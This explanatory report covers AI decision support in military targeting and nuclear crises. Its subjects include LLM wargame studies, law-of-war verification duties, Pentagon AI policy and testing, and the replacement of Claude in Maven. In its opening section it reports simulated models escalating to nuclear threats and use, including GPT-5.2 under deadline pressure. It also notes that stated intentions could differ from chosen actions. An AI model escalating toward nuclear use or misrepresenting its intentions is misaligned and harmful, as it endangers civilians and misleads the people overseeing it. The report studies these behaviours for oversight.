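Researchers can't safely test AI advice in a real nuclear crisis, so they simulate one. Payne had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

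Only some of the games had a deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself, and its counts are calculated from Payne's published win rates.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it was about to lose. A test without deadlines would not have shown this. No model gave in or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

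The samples are tiny, and the deadline was written into the scenario and did not reduce the models' computing time. The result therefore concerns how models respond to a closing opportunity and gives little evidence of how they reason in a hurry. The games also had winners, which may have discouraged compromise. *The Prompt War* (2025) found a weaker effect of urgency in an experiment that varied seven features of a proposed military intervention and ran each version 100 times. Domestic support and the chance of success influenced the models most, while a closing window of opportunity mattered only in combination with other factors.

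Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also chose no escalation most often, in 58 per cent.

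The inconsistency is more troubling for a commander than the averages. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, even though only the order of the options changed between runs. A leader with time for one question could be advised to threaten nuclear force when a second attempt would have recommended restraint. A model can answer the same question several times in seconds, so staff can show the leader the spread of answers.

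Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose those options more often. These differences could be reasonable, because countries' situations differ, and the benchmark has no correct answers. Its fixed list of options leaves out much of what a real adviser might suggest, such as calling the other side.

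Other studies suggest that instructions can change this behaviour. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) revisited an earlier wargame in which all five models had tended to escalate and found that two simple, non-technical changes to the set-up substantially reduced escalation. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) notes that wargame results are mixed and that AI does not always make escalation more likely. However, the strikes in Drinkall's simulations became more harmful as each crisis went on.

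None of these experiments tested what a president would do with a model's advice. The models played leaders or recommended moves, with no voters, allies or families at risk, and developers have since replaced most of them with stronger ones. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in the same scenario, but the experts were not taking the models' advice. The aircraft identification test by Kahn and colleagues gave people AI advice under time pressure, but their task was far simpler than deciding whether to start a war. A more useful experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice, allow some groups five minutes and others several hours, and include a false report that only the groups with more time could identify as false.

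## Rules, testing and responsibility

No general rule sets a minimum time an officer must spend on a recommendation before approving an attack. The law of war requires whatever checks are feasible in the circumstances. US policy has a special review for weapons that choose their own targets, but for software that proposes targets, it leaves most questions to general principles and to commanders.

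### Feasible precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security describes these duties as binding customary law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* applies them to US forces in the 2026 war and adds that nobody should base a targeting decision solely on an AI recommendation.

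Many governments take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including the military circumstances. Those circumstances include the time available. A captain with 80 seconds to stop a missile can check its speed, its course and whether it answers an IFF signal, but the law does not require a search of public maps. A staff that has had a building on file for ten years has time to look at a recent image and consult another agency. Just Security argues that feasibility requires, at a minimum, reasonably current target data.

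Software can make more checks feasible. A small staff might reasonably say it had no time to compare 1,000 targets with a public map, but that excuse is much weaker if software can make the comparison in minutes.

Lawyers disagree about whether a force can use lack of time as a defence when it set the pace itself. Suppose a command plans to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of a war but has enough analysts to check only 600. Its defenders can argue that surprise is a military circumstance, because an enemy with a day's warning will disperse its missiles and use them. Critics can reply that the plan caused the shortage, and that the command could have assigned more analysts or left 400 targets for later. The defence is fairly strong for aircraft and launchers that are about to move, but weak for a building that will still be there the next day.

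A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal called the duty to verify targets high but not absolute. It also said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. That part of the duty applies well before an attack, when they have more time.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, says in its 1987 commentary on Article 57 that commanders with even slight doubt must ask for more information and, if necessary, order more reconnaissance. The ICRC holds that AI software should support human judgement without replacing it, and that people need time to assess the output even if this slows the process. It wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts others, but for decision support it relies mainly on existing law and recommendations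 for careful use.

### Who answers for a mistake

Just Security argues that targeting officers, lawyers and the approving commander all share the duty to verify a target, even when another agency supplied the data. Sharing the duty creates more chances to catch a mistake but makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for missing one.

A war crimes conviction usually requires intent and knowledge. Just Security argued that a mistake caused by an outdated record falls well short of that if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. It also thought commanders were unlikely to be liable for their subordinates' mistake in Minab unless someone had specifically warned them about the wrong label. Later reports said commanders had bypassed general warnings about old intelligence, which strengthens the case against them but may not meet this test.

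An easier route under US military law is a charge of dereliction of duty, which requires proof that a person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and negligently failed to perform it. According to Just Security, the offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who left a record uncorrected or an engineer who designed a misleading display. Prosecutors would also have to trace the failure to a particular person, which is difficult without a record of what each reviewer saw.

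The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how responsibility can be lost when one organisation acts on another's information. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign advised against holding the aircrew responsible, because others had given them the wrong target. It also advised against trying to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. A platform that combines 179 data sources could let many more people argue that they relied on wrong information from someone else.

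### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

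Under the directive, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this review, even if they find and rank possible targets for the operator.

Maven sends recommendations to people, so it largely falls outside these categories. If it proposes 1,000 targets and an officer approves each one after ten seconds, the directive's special review does not apply because no autonomous weapon is involved. Targeting doctrine, the law of war and commanders' orders determine how old the data may be and how carefully someone must check it.

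Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told Congress in September 2026 that the debate should not focus solely on autonomy. Oliverio reports that Chapa also wanted policymakers to ask how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions. These questions apply as much to software that recommends a target as to a weapon that fires by itself.

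Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936 in November 2024 as a single policy for AI throughout defence, from weapons to office software. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for its AI. Using one policy avoids a gap between the rules for weapons and those for decision support, but commanders still have to judge how much checking a particular case needs.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

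The Pentagon adopted its own principles for all military AI in 2020 and turned them into a plan with 64 tasks in 2022. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that prioritizes speed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October, says the strategy calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing. The strategy also calls for models free of suppliers' policies that might limit lawful military uses, and for measures of how new AI affects military missions.

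Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the strategy created a board with power to waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not in statute. The strategy also requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. They agree that many of the old barriers needed to go, but worry that the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. If operators discover a model's weaknesses for themselves during a war, they may stop using it, and the department will have gained little from adopting it quickly.

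Thirty days can be enough for a useful test of a model if the department prepares in advance. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 representative cases, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. Testing it to the same standard in each of six conditions, such as snow, desert and cities, would take 1,800 cases. At ten minutes per answer, marking would take 300 hours, which ten experts could finish in a week.

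Someone has to collect those cases and establish the correct answers beforehand, and the department has to employ the ten experts. The test also covers only the model. To learn how a tired staff uses the model, the department needs an exercise, which may take months to organise.

A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month deadline. One of its four aims was assurance, which means ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable. But Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum didn't name an office to do this work or direct money to it.

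### Proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved stricter rules on 10 June 2026 in its draft of the annual defence bill. The rules cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. People would have to be able to supervise and stop the systems, which would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The department would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

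The records of target selection could be the most valuable part for decision support. After a mistaken strike, investigators could see whether the software had displayed or hidden a warning about old data. The central record could also help before a strike, because one command could learn about another's near miss.

The draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It left out a senator's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so a model could still help choose the targets a president considers.

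The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that Hegseth had ordered the office cut by more than half, and that it had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

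On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill includes sections on the availability of the test office's annual reports, a repository for testing, and a trial of automated data security tools for AI. It was still a draft on 9 December, when *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) described its oversight measures. The committee's June rules on AI will bind the Pentagon only if the final law contains them.

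### The responsible-AI office and the senators' request

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is responsible for putting the department's AI principles into practice. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the department was restructuring its AI office.

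Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports from the audit that a council for solving shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials had other priorities. During that time, officials, including some from the Joint Staff and Air Force, ran into problems that the council might have helped with. By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan.

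GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025, asking each about one AI project. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know. Four had not identified any operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, so this sample can't show how common these gaps are. The Marine Corps answered that the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, which is especially relevant to targeting.

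The vacancies make it harder for one service to learn from another's mistakes. They are not evidence that any particular system is unsafe, because the services and agencies do much of the work themselves. GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email, but GAO still listed them as open in late October. The department seems unlikely to meet the staffing recommendation if it does not expect to hire anyone.

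In September, senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for investigations by inspectors general, who can examine classified records. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that their letter cited the Minab strike and a second case, in which US forces aborted an interdiction mission. Special Operations Command Pacific had reportedly distributed intelligence containing false AI-generated information.

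The letter relied on press reports and contained no new evidence about either case. The senators also asked investigators to look for serious failures that the military had not disclosed. This could be the most useful part of the request, because two cases reported in the press cannot show how often such mistakes happen.

### What a sound test would measure

A sound test would follow each case from the sensor's observation to the officer's decision. The public figures below relate to the five most important measures, but each covers only one step, tool, strike or part of a network.

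| Measure | Related public figure |
|---|---|
| Median and worst-case time from capture to decision | In the third DASH experiment, people took about 19 minutes to generate plans and software took under one minute |
| Data age at approval | The images used for the Minab target were reportedly seven years old |
| Share of recommendations that staff reject | Evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best DASH tool's plans valid, which is a measure of the plans and not of the staff |
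| Errors by condition | In 2024, Maven was reportedly right about 60 per cent of the time overall and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as snow |
| Performance with links cut | Army evaluators called the NGC2 transport layer resilient, in an exercise that did not push it to full capacity |

The Pentagon may have much better figures that it keeps secret. If it published every error rate, an enemy would learn which conditions to exploit. It could instead publish overall times and data ages, and give the detailed error rates to inspectors and congressional committees.

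Testers need both the median time to a decision and the slowest cases. Suppose 60 of 100 recommendations get a decision in six minutes, 25 take half an hour, and 15 expire before anyone reaches them. The median is six minutes, even though 40 took half an hour or got no decision. A report that counted only completed decisions would leave out the 15 that expired.

The median age of target data can obscure a few very old records. If analysts checked 980 of 1,000 targets within the past week and last checked the other 20 seven years ago, the median age is less than a week. Tests should therefore report the oldest records and count how many are older than the commander allows. They should measure age at the moment of approval and again at the moment of attack.

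The rate at which staff reject the AI's recommendations means little unless testers have included some that they know are wrong. Testers should also count the good recommendations that staff reject, since a team could catch every mistake by rejecting everything.

Average accuracy can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model correctly labels 95 per cent of 900 desert images but only 50 per cent of 100 snow images. Its overall accuracy is 90.5 per cent, but if the force fights in snow, half the labels will be wrong. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models or models with access to a database may do much better, but the wide range supports testing each task separately.

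The organisers could test performance with links cut by running the same cases with full bandwidth, a tenth of it, and none. They should record how many decisions the staff complete and how often they act on an outdated track. They should then restore the link and check whether the software merges the reports correctly.

Test results apply only to the version tested. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer 95 per cent of the same 1,000 cases correctly. If they make entirely different mistakes, the new model gets 50 cases wrong that the old one got right. Staff who had learned where the old model failed would have to learn where the new one fails, even though the accuracy score had not changed.

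### Replacing Anthropic's models

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace Claude, an AI model that was already part of its targeting platform. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wanted contract terms that barred its use for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes. When they could not agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

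Anthropic and the Pentagon are still in court over the Pentagon's designations of the company as a supply chain risk. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that in October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

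Claude was part of Maven when the war against Iran began on 28 February. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The deadline passed on 2 September. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

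Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying that Maven had switched models "months ago", but this does not show whether that was during the 38-day campaign or afterwards. The department kept Maven in use while it changed the model, and the number of users roughly doubled between January and September.

It is less clear whether the recommendations stayed as good. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. He gave no error rates, and he was defending his own department's decision. Users might also prefer a faster model without noticing that it makes more mistakes. A better comparison would give the old and new models the same target files and count each model's mistakes.

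Michael said the earlier reliance on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors. By May, the department had increased the number of suppliers approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. This gives it more bargaining power and choice. But before a newly approved supplier's model can replace the old one, engineers have to connect it to Maven's data and tools, adjust the instructions written for the old model, and test the result. Users then have to learn the new model's weaknesses.

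The department could prepare for the next switch between models by running a second model on a sample of real cases every week. Staff could also practise switching during an exercise, when a failure would do little harm. This preparation would use some of the department's scarce classified computing power. Contracts could require suppliers to keep a model available for a fixed period after a dispute, to give the military time to test a replacement.

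Having several models does not protect against the loss of the platform that connects them. If two models fail independently and each is unavailable 2 per cent of the time, staff would lose both only 0.04 per cent of the time. If both depend on one platform that is also unavailable 2 per cent of the time, that figure rises to about 2 per cent. Replacing Palantir would probably take much longer than replacing Claude, because it would mean moving Maven's data connections, maps and approval procedures, and retraining more than 100,000 users.
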